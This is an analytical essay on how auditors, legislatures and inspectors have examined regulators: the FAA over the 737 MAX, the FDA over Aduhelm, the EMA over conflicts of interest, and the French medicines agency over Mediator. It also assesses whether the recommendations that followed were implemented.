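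Richard Kucera, formerly of GE, said he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass the tests. An auditor might find the test record properly signed and have no reason to suspect a conflict of interest. Until December 2020, employees of aircraft manufacturers lacked the federal whistleblower protections that airline employees had. Congress extended similar protections to them, and to manufacturers' contractors and suppliers, in the law it passed after the MAX crashes.

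Taddonio (2021) reports in *Senate Whistleblower Report* that the FAA told Reuters it took whistleblowers' allegations seriously and did not tolerate retaliation. Boeing replied that many of the concerns were already public and that it had worked to address them.

### Unanswered requests and an allegation of obstruction

Wicker sent the FAA seven letters with 30 specific requests. By December 2020, more than half of the requests were still unanswered or incomplete. The Senate Commerce Committee had reviewed about 13,000 pages of documents according to its report, or more than 15,000 according to its *Wicker Releases Committee's FAA Investigation Report*. It asked to interview 21 FAA employees and interviewed ten. Three others left the agency before the committee could speak to them.

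Lawyers at the Department of Transportation handled all the requests, and the committee found it could not deal effectively with the FAA directly. The lawyers agreed to list which documents answered which request, then refused, saying this was not their responsibility. The committee also accused them of improper redactions. Some of the delay was due to ongoing criminal investigations of the same events.

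The committee claimed that the Constitution required the department to produce the documents, citing the section that gives Congress its legislative powers. That section does not mention documents, and a chairman's letter, unlike a subpoena, carries no threat of contempt. The department could therefore delay with little legal risk.

The Senate Commerce Committee also alleged that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the inspector general's review of the crashes. If true, this would cast doubt on the inspector general's findings on the MAX as well as the leaders' conduct. The findings relied on evidence from FAA staff, and interference with that evidence could have made FAA managers seem less informed than they were.

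The committee stated as fact that the department's lawyers "failed to produce" documents it had requested and "improperly redacted" others, but it wrote only that the FAA's leaders "may have" obstructed the inspector general. Neither its list of findings nor Wicker's press release names an official or describes an act of obstruction. The unanswered letters make the allegation more plausible, because they show that the department resisted one outside inquiry into the FAA. But the department's lawyers managed the replies to the committee, whereas the allegation is about the FAA's leaders.

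The FAA responded to the report as a whole, saying that it was reviewing the document carefully and that the committee itself acknowledged that some of the allegations were unsubstantiated. That is a fair point about a finding that begins with "may have", but it does not answer the allegation. The committee referred some matters to the inspector general for further investigation. This was reasonable for most of its findings but awkward for this one, because the inspector general was the alleged victim.

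### Biogen's records and the approval of Aduhelm

The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees began investigating Aduhelm in June 2021, less than three weeks after the FDA approved the drug. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), drew on more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen, including papers for Biogen's board, internal FDA correspondence and messages between senior people on both sides. The committees also obtained the FDA's unpublished review of its own dealings with Biogen.

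In June 2019, three months after Biogen stopped its two main trials, the FDA and the company agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. The FDA's statisticians took part at first. After they raised concerns, around October 2019, the working group stopped inviting them.

The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee that met in November 2020. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and the oncology office had first obtained agreement within the agency. The statisticians saw the Biogen draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's internal review found that the document leaned towards approval and did not give the statisticians' views equal weight.

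Biogen's files contained a draft in which the FDA asked the company to move a paragraph the agency had written into Biogen's section. The committees compared this draft with the published document and found that Biogen had made the change. The advisers therefore read at least one argument as Biogen's that the FDA had written. An auditor who looked only at the published document could not have discovered this.

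Company records were also the only source for what Biogen thought of the FDA's decisions. The FDA approved Aduhelm for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only patients at an early stage. Leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's team worried that the broad label would damage the company's credibility, but the company had "NO plan to push back", according to a planning document. The FDA narrowed the label a month after approval. The committees devoted much of the rest of their report to the drug's price of $56,000 a year, which the FDA does not set and which an audit of the agency would normally have left out.

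The FDA switched to accelerated approval quickly, but the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees overstated how quickly. They wrote that the agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched and granted accelerated approval after just three weeks of review. The three weeks ran from an internal council's unfavourable discussion on 7 April 2021 to 28 April, when the FDA told Biogen about the switch. The agency approved the drug on 7 June, nearly six weeks later. It had also listed accelerated approval as an option in 2019, though it does not seem to have considered it seriously then.

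The FDA's internal review acknowledged that its close collaboration with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects", but found it appropriate because patients had so few treatments and one trial looked very promising. The head of the FDA's neuroscience office had thought that trial might be "a home run".

The committees replied that the FDA had agreed to the working group in June 2019, before anyone had done the analysis that might justify such optimism. The main questions about the data remained open until late September. This is a good objection to the FDA's stated reason, but it doesn't rule out the simpler argument that a regulator may reasonably help a company make sense of confusing data on an untreatable disease. The FDA accepted that its records and its use of the joint document had fallen short, and told the committees in August 2022 that it was still carrying out its own reviewers'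 recommendations.

### Thirteen meetings or at least 40

According to HHS OIG, the FDA's administrative file on aducanumab recorded 13 meetings with Biogen, only five of them between July 2019 and July 2020, when the working group was active. The congressional committees counted at least 40 over roughly the same 12 months.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | Meetings documented in the FDA's file | Whole file | 13 |
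| HHS OIG | Meetings documented in the FDA's file | July 2019 to July 2020 | 5 |
| House committees | Working-group meetings | July 2019 to June 2020 | At least 40 |
| House committees | Meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges | July 2019 to June 2020 | At least 115 |

The congressional figures are approximate. A breakdown in the same report gives 52 working-group meetings and 66 other calls and e-mail exchanges, for a total of 118. The committees and HHS OIG may also have counted different kinds of meeting, such as formal meetings or working-group sessions, and it is unclear how many of the five are among the 40. But no plausible correction would close a gap of this size.

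Records of the missing meetings existed, but many were outside the FDA's archive. An FDA reviewer told the committees that Biogen kept the records of the working-group meetings and e-mailed them to the agency. The FDA admitted that it had not archived all of them before approving the drug. Its guidance made a project manager responsible for filing records of "substantive" calls with companies but did not define the word. The only official records of the 66 calls and e-mail exchanges were messages such as those arranging them.

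HHS OIG's comparison of 24 drugs assumed that their files were about equally complete. The table at the end of its report lists eight meetings for aducanumab, 18 for eteplirsen and 15 for brigatinib, a cancer drug whose approval raised no concerns. By these counts, the FDA's contact with Biogen, the maker of aducanumab, looks unremarkable, although the agency's own reviewers considered it atypical.

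Any auditor who relies on a regulator's own file can be misled by what it omits. If staff keep poor records of an unusually close relationship, the file will make the relationship look normal, and the auditor may judge the agency more favorably as a result. Checking that every document in the file is genuine would not reveal what is missing.

The committees found the gap by asking the FDA and Biogen separately for lists of their meetings and conversations since January 2018, requesting the supporting documents, and merging the results. They also found four meetings mentioned in other documents for which the FDA could produce no summary or other record. An inspector general could do the same by asking a company for its list and issuing a subpoena if it refused. For a sample of 24 drugs, this would mean 24 more requests, which is much less work than reading half a million pages for each drug.

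Even lists from both the regulator and the company can miss a contact that neither side wrote down or wants to disclose. Whistleblowers and journalists can help uncover such contacts. The news site STAT revealed that the FDA's neuroscience head and Biogen's research chief had discussed the stopped trials at a conference in May 2019, a month before the formal meeting that led to the working group. The FDA told the committees that such conversations were common at conferences.

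The committees had a fuller record of one drug than HHS OIG had of any drug, but they had not examined other drugs in the same way. They relied on the FDA's internal review to show that regular meetings of this kind were unusual.

### Party politics and timing

The choice of targets was less partisan than the Democrats' role in the House reports suggests. Democratic staff wrote the report on the MAX, and two Democratic chairs released the one on Aduhelm, but the FDA had approved Aduhelm under a Democratic president. Wicker, a Republican, also criticised his own party's administration when he accused the FAA's leaders and the Transportation Department's lawyers in 2020. A committee has less obvious reason to exaggerate when it embarrasses its own side, so the Senate's complaints about the department are more credible.

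Party matters more in how a committee writes up what it finds. Unlike GAO, a committee's majority can publish without showing the agency a draft or printing its reply. If the agencies had commented on drafts, the FDA would probably have objected to the three weeks in the Aduhelm report, and the FAA to the unqualified "complicit" in the Senate's. Committees could also publish sooner because they had this freedom. The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) announced preliminary findings in March 2020, three months before the inspector general finished the timeline.

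An inquiry also depends on who controls the chamber. The House Oversight Committee's *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022) appeared on 29 December 2022, days before Republicans took over the House and its committees. Maloney and Pallone, the two chairs, had no time left to hold hearings on their findings or press the FDA about them.

All three inquiries were fire-alarm oversight, meaning they began after a disaster or a public outcry. Each took 18 to 20 months, so no committee could examine many decisions in such detail.

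Even a complaint made before a regulator's decision may not prompt an outside inquiry. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to the FDA in December 2020 and again in January 2021 about the agency's closeness to Biogen, and called for an investigation. The FDA investigated itself, interviewing six members of staff and completing a report on 30 May 2021, eight days before it approved the drug. It did not publish the report, and the congressional investigation began only after the approval.

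## How European bodies have examined the European Medicines Agency

At the FDA, one senior official can approve a drug against the advice of the reviewers, as happened with eteplirsen. In the European Union, more people share the decision. A company applies to the EMA, where a scientific committee chooses two of its members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment. They evaluate the company's data and other available evidence, the other members review their work, and the committee adopts an opinion collectively. The European Commission then formally decides whether the medicine may be sold, and it usually follows the opinion.

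Most of the people who do this scientific work are not EMA staff. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012), the agency drew on about 3,800 outside experts and a network of more than 40 national authorities. The EMA pays those authorities for their work, and their representatives dominate the management board that sets the payments. The EMA told the auditors that it had repeatedly proposed paying actual costs instead, but that the board had not accepted this.

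The European Parliament, the Court of Auditors and the European Ombudsman have examined the EMA. They mostly asked whether the people who assess medicines were too close to the companies that make them.

### The dispute over the agency's accounts

Each year the European Parliament decides whether to grant the EMA's director a "discharge", which approves how the agency carried out its budget. Withholding it is a public rebuke but does not reverse any opinion on a medicine. On 10 May 2011 the Parliament voted by 626 to 23 to postpone the discharge for 2009 (European Parliament, *2009 discharge*, 2011).

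Besides conflicts of interest, another reason was the Court of Auditors' qualified opinion on whether the agency's transactions were legal and regular. Scrip's *Parliament insists EMA sorts out conflicts policies by June* reported a further concern that nothing properly guaranteed the independence of the experts who evaluate medicines. The Parliament later approved the accounts after improvements in procurement, according to *Begroting 2009 CEPOL en EMA goedgekeurd; nog geen décharge Raad van Ministers*, a notice on a Dutch parliamentary news site. The Parliament also warned the agency to carry out every action in the audit reports before the next discharge, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files.

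Conflicts of interest were the main reason for a second delay. In May 2012 the Parliament postponed the discharge for 2010, this time by only 340 votes to 268. The Parliament's *2010 discharge* called for a "genuine mechanism" to check the declarations in which experts list their links to companies. The Parliament also wanted to wait for the Court's special report on conflicts of interest, which it had requested a year earlier. The Court adopted that report on 5 September 2012, and the Parliament approved the accounts seven weeks later.

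### What the Court of Auditors found

The Court examined four agencies whose decisions affect public health and safety: the EMA and the EU agencies for aviation safety, chemicals and food safety. Its auditors read policies, declarations of interests, committee minutes and personnel files. They also sent a questionnaire, met managers and board members, and checked how each agency had applied its rules to individuals. Because the EU had no comprehensive rules on conflicts of interest, the Court based its criteria partly on OECD guidelines.

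The Court declined to judge individual conflicts because it thought that would involve arbitrary judgements. It also said it could not assess whether the agencies used valid methods to evaluate industry-funded research. Companies run most of the trials behind an application, so the audit did not cover the scientific core of the EMA's work.

The Court concluded that none of the four agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately, although the EMA and the food safety agency had the most advanced policies. The EMA had the clearest criteria for its experts, with a matrix that linked each kind of interest to a restriction, but it did not always apply them. It gave two committee members the lowest risk level although both had worked for pharmaceutical companies whose activities called for a higher one.

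In one case, the Commission appointed an expert to a scientific committee before the EMA had assessed the expert's declaration of interests. The EMA then found interests that ruled out membership, but it had no power to dismiss the expert. The expert kept attending meetings, and the Commission later reappointed the expert for three years. By then the declaration no longer mentioned those interests and did not match the expert's published CV.

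The Court also found gaps in the rules themselves. The EMA replied that it had already closed many of them:

| What the Court found at the EMA | What the EMA said it had changed |
|---|---|
| It did not adequately screen candidates before their appointment | It screens committee members before formal nomination (September 2011) |
| It ignored shares held by an expert's spouse | It counts the current direct interests of household members (April 2012) |
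| An expert with a grant from a company could lead the review of that company's medicine | It restricts experts whose institutions receive such grants (April 2012) |
| It had no procedure for experts or board members who failed to declare an interest | It can open "breach of trust" proceedings against experts (April 2012) and board members (June 2012) |
| It did not publish the minutes of its scientific committees | It began publishing them in stages (July 2012) |

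The European Court of Auditors did not evaluate most of these changes, because they came after its fieldwork in October 2011. When the Parliament approved the accounts, it therefore had the EMA's description of the new rules but no independent finding that they worked.

The EMA maintained that it managed conflicts adequately. It pointed out that the OECD guidelines were not binding on it, and argued that peer review and collective opinions protect its science from any one expert's bias. This defence is reasonable for ordinary committee members but weaker for rapporteurs, because the other members start from the rapporteur's assessment. The Court also found that the EMA had no procedure for checking conflicts when a committee appointed a rapporteur.

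The agency also warned that very strict rules could exclude the best scientists and lead to worse assessments. In its public response to the audit, it described one compromise, which was to treat specialists with serious conflicts of interest as "expert witnesses" who only provide information and answer questions.

The Court and the EMA disagreed about how far to check experts' declarations of interests. The Court wanted the EMA to compare declarations with information it already held, such as CVs and earlier declarations. The EMA preferred to publish the declarations and check some of them afterwards, and it thought searching the media and websites for undeclared interests would not be cost-effective. Publication exposes an omission only if someone outside the agency knows enough about the expert to notice it.

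The Court did not re-examine the science behind the agency's opinions on medicines, so its audit could not show whether a conflicted expert had ever changed one. The food safety agency had done this kind of review for two experts who resigned after it began breach of trust proceedings against them, checking the work they had contributed to for signs of bias.

### Meetings before a company applies

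In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry on her own initiative into the EMA's dealings with companies before they apply for a drug's approval. A company can ask the agency for scientific advice, for example on how to design a trial. If the same experts later evaluate the trial, they may be reluctant to criticise a design they recommended. The House committees raised a similar concern about the FDA's work with Biogen, but they investigated one drug, whereas the *Strategic inquiry into pre‐submission activities organised by the European Medicines Agency* (2017) covered the EMA's general arrangements.

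The European Medicines Agency (2017) replied by letter on 29 August. It argued that the law required its pre-submission activities and that they helped patients get promising medicines sooner, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement*. Its director, Guido Rasi, added that the agency had to limit what it took on because of the disruption from Brexit, which required it to move from London.

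A month later, O'Reilly's staff met the agency at its offices for nearly four hours, according to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*. O'Reilly then consulted the public. Health Action International (2019), a campaign group that took part, said the questions included how the EMA uses experts and whether its scientific advice should be more transparent.

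O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019, two years after opening it, because she considered no further inquiries justified. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR on how the European Medicines Agency engages* acknowledged that the early contacts may have some positive consequences. She suggested that the EMA separate, as far as possible, the experts who advise a company from those who lead the later evaluation, and that it publish more about the advice. In November 2019 her office, assessing its own work, announced that the inquiry had strengthened the "transparency and objectivity" of the EMA's assessments. Measuring objectivity would require comparing opinions on medicines whose developers had received advice with opinions on medicines whose developers had not.

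### Why EU bodies rarely review a single opinion

None of these three inquiries checked whether the EMA's file on a particular medicine supported its opinion, or compared a set of opinions, as GAO and HHS OIG did with FDA decisions. Ombudsman case 1475/2016/JAS, on the EMA's review of the safety of HPV vaccines, may come closest. But the Ombudsman investigates maladministration, so the case examined how the agency had handled the review, not whether its scientific conclusion was right.

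The Parliament's discharge procedure and the Court of Auditors have financial remits, so their work is even further from the science. The Court has continued to audit the EMA's management, and its 2025 special report on critical shortages of medicines covered the agency's part in managing them. The Court could probably examine whether the EMA assesses medicines consistently, since inconsistency is a management problem, but it would have to hire scientists or borrow them from the small pool that the EMA also uses.

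The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decision on a medicine, but only if someone sues, and the plaintiff is usually a company that wants its product approved. Patients who suspect that the EMA has recommended a bad drug have a harder time bringing a case. The Commission could order a review, but it would be examining an opinion on which it had already based a decision.

The EMA's collective procedure makes individual decisions harder to audit. GAO could show that the Plan B decision was unusual by looking at who had signed the letter, but an EMA committee issues its opinion as a body. Some of the work behind that opinion takes place in national authorities, which the EMA told the Court it could not control, so an auditor might have to investigate in several countries to learn fully how the opinion was reached.

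### The French inspectors and Mediator

A national health minister can ask a much broader question. In November 2010 the French minister asked the Inspection générale des affaires sociales, the government's health and social affairs inspectorate, why the drug Mediator had stayed on sale. The French company Servier had sold it from 1976 to 2009, to be taken alongside a diet by people with diabetes or high blood fats. Many doctors prescribed it for weight loss, and it could damage the heart valves.

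Three inspectors, two of them doctors, had six weeks to produce *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011). They used about 100 interviews and 40 years of scientific and administrative files, and supported their account with nearly 200 annexes. They delivered the report on 15 January 2011, according to the government's answer to a question from Grenet, a member of parliament (*Question écrite n° 98529*). By comparison, the US inspector general took more than a year to complete its timeline of the 737 MAX.

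The inspectors began with how the body processes benfluorex, the active ingredient of Mediator. The body converts it into other substances, including norfenfluramine, a powerful appetite suppressant. Servier's slimming drugs Ponderal and Isomeride also produce norfenfluramine. France restricted those two drugs in 1995 because of their link with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease, and suspended them in 1997. At the inspectors' request, scientists at the French medicines agency, AFSSAPS, wrote a note on benfluorex, which showed that the recommended doses of all three drugs produced about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood.

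The files showed that in 1995 the French health ministry banned benfluorex from medicines that pharmacists mix to order, because it was an appetite suppressant. The medicines agency left Mediator, which contained the same substance, on the market because it did not class the drug as an appetite suppressant. The agency had also decided that the evidence did not support using Mediator for diabetes, and in April 1997 it finally removed that use from the licence. Seven weeks later it restored the use in a letter to Servier. The inspectors concluded that only a manager in the agency's evaluation department could have ordered the letter.

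The inspectors judged that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. That February, a doctor reported a case of heart valve disease in a patient taking the drug, and a case of pulmonary arterial hypertension followed in June. The agency's drug safety unit urged the head of evaluation to speed up the review of Mediator, and the inspectors found no reply. The unit then left the valve case out of its papers for the national drug safety commission, but included it in a note for the licensing commission, which met a day later. The inspectors could see the difference because they had both sets of papers.

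This was a merits review. Bensadon and colleagues considered the two cases alongside the known dangers of the related drugs and the weak evidence that Mediator helped diabetics, and decided that the risk was not worth taking. They thought the lung case alone would have been enough to reach that conclusion. The drug stayed on sale for another ten years, and they wrote that doubt "benefited the drug and not the patient". Most of their argument rests on facts the agency had in 1999, so it is less open to the charge of hindsight than one based on later deaths would be.

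The inspectors had no legal power to inspect Servier, so they relied on its public documents and its letters to the authorities. They still reported that the company had removed a telling sentence about benfluorex from a document it gave AFSSAPS in 1999. But new documents, some of them important, kept arriving until the end, and the inspectors were not sure they had seen everything. AFSSAPS was defensive at first and cooperated only later.

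Five years earlier, in January 2006, France's court of auditors had criticised AFSSAPS for waiting too long to act on several drugs, including Mediator, while auditing the agency's management, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'étrange confusion de l'ancien directeur de l'AFSSAPS*. In April the agency's director, Jean Marimbert, signed a reply stating that Mediator was no longer on the market, although it was still being sold.

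### The agency's objections

AFSSAPS received the draft on 13 January 2011, two days before the inspectors delivered their report. The inspectors printed AFSSAPS's comments with their replies, as GAO does.

The agency objected to the judgement about 1999. It recalled how hard it had been to withdraw the slimming drugs, when opponents had challenged the decisions in court, partly on the grounds that proof was lacking. The inspectors kept their wording and did not answer the objection. Fear of a lawsuit helps to explain why officials hesitated over Mediator, but the agency had withdrawn the related drugs despite lawsuits.

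A more technical dispute was about the lung disease. By May 2009 AFSSAPS had reports of 28 cases among people who had taken Mediator, and its reviewers attributed only four of them to the drug. The agency estimated total use of Mediator at 7.2 million patient-years. If two to five people per million develop the disease each year without the drug, there should have been 14 to 36 cases even if Mediator had no effect, and 28 is within that range.

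The inspectors replied that the agency's experts had originally assumed a rate of one to two per million, and that AFSSAPS should not change that assumption. The lower rate implies about 7 to 14 cases, and 28 is at least twice as many. They also objected that doctors report only some of the cases they see. The agency answered that nobody can know the reporting rate for a particular drug and side effect, so it could allow for missing cases only in general terms. The inspectors thought it should have tried several plausible reporting rates.

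The inspectors had the stronger argument, because the agency was comparing only the cases that doctors had reported with all the cases that would be expected to occur. If doctors had reported half of them, the true number would have been 56, which is too high on either assumption. The inspectors had asked Bernard Bégaud, a professor of pharmacology in Bordeaux, to check the original calculation rather than rely on their own arithmetic for this part of the report.

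Both disputes stemmed from a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. AFSSAPS wanted good evidence of harm before withdrawing a licence, while the inspectors thought serious suspicion was enough for a drug with so little benefit. A process audit can often avoid this question by applying the agency's own standard, but the inspectors had to choose one. Readers who prefer a stricter test of harm could accept all the inspectors' facts and still think 1999 was too early to withdraw the licence.

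The agency's last objection was that the inspectors should not condemn all of AFSSAPS because of one drug, judged largely in hindsight. It listed other products that it had withdrawn on suspicion alone, including medicines containing cattle extracts during the BSE crisis. The inspectors accepted this in part and limited one of their criticisms to Mediator. AFSSAPS also asked them to describe the licensing commission's 2007 vote to keep the drug on sale as "debatable" rather than "inexplicable", but they changed the word to "incomprehensible" instead.

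## What changed after the audits

Congress can change the law after an inquiry, but GAO and the inspectors general can only make recommendations and later check what the agency did. They publish the results of those checks, so outsiders can follow a recommendation from the audit report until the auditor closes it. Outsiders can also check whether the regulator later made a similar mistake.

### Counting recommendations

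By fiscal year 2025, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, short of its 80% target, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*. The 2024 figure was 70%, but it covered recommendations made only four years earlier. GAO's past data suggested a rate of about 70% after four years and 74% after five, so the extra year probably accounts for more than half of the increase.

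The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, had implemented 70% of GAO's recommendations, and 204 were open in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). These figures exclude recommendations by inspectors general. The department's inspector general made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit of the 737 MAX certification, and 12 were no longer open by June 2026. HHS OIG made two in its report on accelerated approval, and the FDA implemented one. One audit from each office is too few to estimate how often its recommendations are implemented.

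GAO checks on its recommendations about once a year and looks for documents showing what the agency has done. If the agency has not done what GAO intended, but time or circumstances have made the recommendation obsolete, GAO labels it "Closed – not implemented", which means an agency can get a recommendation closed by waiting long enough. HHS OIG also closes recommendations that an agency has refused to carry out, so a count of closed recommendations overstates how much has changed.

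A count of implemented recommendations can mislead, because it gives a new paragraph in a manual the same weight as a new regulation. The auditor also writes the recommendations, and often knows from the agency's comments which ones the agency will accept. An audit office with a target implementation rate of 80% therefore has some incentive to recommend what agencies are willing to do. There is no sign that GAO chooses its recommendations this way, but its implementation rate would not show whether it does.

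GAO partly makes up for this by publishing a list of priority recommendations for each major department. GAO reported that the Department of Transportation implemented three of the 21 on its list in the year to June 2026. That is slow, but GAO picks these from recommendations that are still open, so the list leaves out any important ones the department carried out quickly.

The rate can also understate how effective an audit office is. In 2014, GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in its inventory of federal programmes. The budget office did so in January 2025, more than five years too late to count towards GAO's rate. About 38% of GAO's new reports in 2025 contained no recommendations, and any influence they had on a new law would not appear in the rate either.

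GAO also needs Congress to press agencies that ignore it, and it has had fewer chances to ask for that help in public. Its senior staff testified 46 times in fiscal 2025. The target was 90, and the previous low since 2020 was 57. GAO attributed the drop partly to committees holding fewer hearings.

### What the FAA had not finished

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit and gave a completion date for each. More than five years later, the official tracker still listed two as open and marked both as significant, according to the Department of Transportation OIG.

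One recommendation is that the FAA update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing had qualified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design. The update should address technological advances in older models and exceptions to the rule. Changing a regulation is slow for any agency because it has to propose the change, take comments and answer them. Congress also told the FAA to work with its international partners, whose own regulators have to accept the same aircraft.

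The FAA has also not finished the changes the inspector general wanted in its Aircraft Evaluation Group, which assesses what pilots need to know about a new aircraft. The inspector general wanted the group to document its approvals formally and to record how it conducts operational flight tests and their results. The group also needed fuller written guidance for the boards that recommend pilot training, and more consistent procedures between its offices. The FAA could do most of this without a new regulation, so its failure to finish is harder to excuse.

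These two recommendations address much of what went wrong with MCAS, which Boeing had presented as a small change and, with the FAA's approval, left out of pilots' manuals. Even with both recommendations still open, the FAA could score as high as 86% on this audit by GAO's method, well above the government-wide average.

### What the FDA refused

The FDA refused to have its accelerated approval council give advice whenever there were warning signs, such as disagreement among reviewers. It said this would waste senior officials' time. That objection has some force, because the council has at least ten members and many of them would know little about the drug.

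The FDA's other objection, that officials who gave advice could not hear later appeals, is weaker. If a company appeals against the withdrawal of its drug, the law lets the commissioner appoint someone else to decide, provided that person "has not participated in the proposed withdrawal". The FDA wanted to keep this option, which it had used when the head of its biologics centre decided the appeal over the cancer drug Pepaxto. But HHS OIG had asked the FDA to seek advice before approval, and an official who gave it would not obviously have participated in a withdrawal proposed years later. HHS OIG had also said the FDA could choose to consult only some of the council's members, leaving the others free to hear an appeal.

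HHS OIG did not persuade the FDA to adopt the recommendation, and OIG closed it as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA can still consult the council about a difficult drug, but it does not have to say in advance when it will.

The FDA accepted the recommendation on meeting records but said its updated procedures were already sufficient. HHS OIG asked for documentation of those procedures and closed this recommendation as implemented on the same day as the other. The procedures alone may have satisfied HHS OIG. To find out whether staff now record their meetings, an auditor would have to compare the FDA's files with companies' lists of meetings, as the House committees did for Aduhelm.

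### The aircraft certification law

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The inspector general's 14 recommendations came two months later, so they cannot have influenced the Act, but several of its provisions address problems that earlier inquiries had found.

| What the Act requires or provides | Earlier inquiries into the same problem |
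|---|---|
| The FAA must approve individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf | The inspector general's 2011 audit, after a congressman objected to companies choosing them |
| The FAA must review whether it has enough engineers and technical expertise | The inspector general's 2015 audit and the Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave | The Joint Authorities Technical Review and a whistleblower's simulator test |
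| The FAA must revise the Changed Product Rule | The Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gain federal whistleblower protection | The Senate committee's work with whistleblowers |

The last of these has the clearest origin. The Senate Commerce Committee, which played a leading part in drafting the Act, named five whistleblowers from the FAA and Boeing who had shaped its approach. It said it had tried to honour them by addressing many of their concerns. The committee may have wanted to show that its sources mattered, but it also knows best whom it listened to.

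For the other provisions, the table shows only that somebody had raised the problem first. The House committee, the Senate committee and the international panel were at work before the Act passed, while journalists were publishing leaked documents and the victims' families were lobbying Congress. Several of these groups wanted much the same changes, so Congress might have written a similar law even if one of the inquiries had never taken place.

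The crashes seem to have mattered most. The inspector general had criticised the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2011 and 2015, yet in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. The two audits gave the drafters of the 2020 Act a record of long-standing problems, which probably strengthened the case for reform, but the audits alone had not brought it about.

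The FAA was also slow to carry out the Act. It missed the deadline of 22 September 2021 for reviewing its workforce. By that November it had not carried out the first annual survey of its employees' views on safety or proposed the rule requiring manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. It issued that rule in April 2024. Meanwhile, the FAA's Boeing office was investigating new complaints of undue pressure on company employees who did the agency's work.

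The Act had set dates, so missed deadlines were at least easy to see, and the Senate committee could question the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, about them at a hearing. When an agency is late in carrying out an inspector general's recommendation, the inspector general can only set a new date or complain to Congress.

### The accelerated approval reforms

The President signed the accelerated approval reforms on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending law. They let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug and give the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails. They also created the accelerated approval council.

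The House committees published their report on Aduhelm the same day, too late to influence the text of the law. Their investigation may have influenced it, because it had been running for 18 months and one of the two committees, Energy and Commerce, also writes drug legislation. HHS OIG's report on overdue confirmatory trials came out three months before the law, but after the House had passed a bill with accelerated approval reforms in June 2022. So although the new power over trials looks like a response to that report, the inspector general's figures may only have helped the provision survive the final negotiations.

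HHS OIG's report on overdue trials contained no recommendations, so the office's implementation rate would not include any effect the report had on changes to the law.

Other events were pushing Congress the same way. The approval of Aduhelm had caused a public outcry. The confirmatory trial for HPC, the drug against premature birth, had failed in 2019, but the company refused to withdraw the drug, and patients kept taking it during the two-year wait for a hearing. HPC gave supporters of a faster withdrawal procedure an argument that didn't depend on the audits.

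The faster procedure appears to work. The FDA took about two and a half years to withdraw HPC after proposing to do so. It proposed withdrawing Pepaxto in 2023 and finished about seven months later. Pepaxto was an easier case, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States and few patients stood to lose access.

The council had made less visible progress. It met twice in 2023 to discuss policy on the new powers, but the FDA's one-page account of the council's work that year gave no details of the discussions. Congress had not required the council to look at any particular drug. HHS OIG's proposed triggers would have added such a requirement.

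### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without its four bolts, and Boeing could find no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers and named weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor.

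The accident is weak evidence that the 14 recommendations from 2021 failed. It was a production failure, whereas with MCAS the FAA had misunderstood a design. The FAA could have carried out all 14 recommendations and still not noticed that Boeing's workers were opening panels without recording it.

The 2015 audit found that the FAA spent much of its supervision of companies on paperwork. The agency still had this habit more than eight years later, when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's head, told senators that before the accident the agency had been too hands-off, with too much emphasis on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. He was talking about factories, while the 2015 audit covered delegated certification work, but the habit is the same. After the accident the FAA put more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited how many 737s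 the company could build each month.

Before the panel came off, the inspector general had already begun auditing how the FAA supervised Boeing's production, much as its earlier auditors had visited Boeing while the FAA was certifying the MAX. In October 2024 it reported that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems were not effective, and made 16 recommendations. Again, auditing the right subject was not enough to prevent an accident, because the auditors were studying how the FAA supervised the factory and had little chance of finding four missing bolts.

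### Elevidys

The FDA's handling of Elevidys came closer to repeating its handling of eteplirsen. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease eteplirsen treats, and Sarepta makes both. In June 2023, six months after the reforms became law, the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The approval relied on a surrogate, the amount of a shortened form of dystrophin the therapy produced. Reviewers had opposed the approval, but Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's biologics centre, overruled them.

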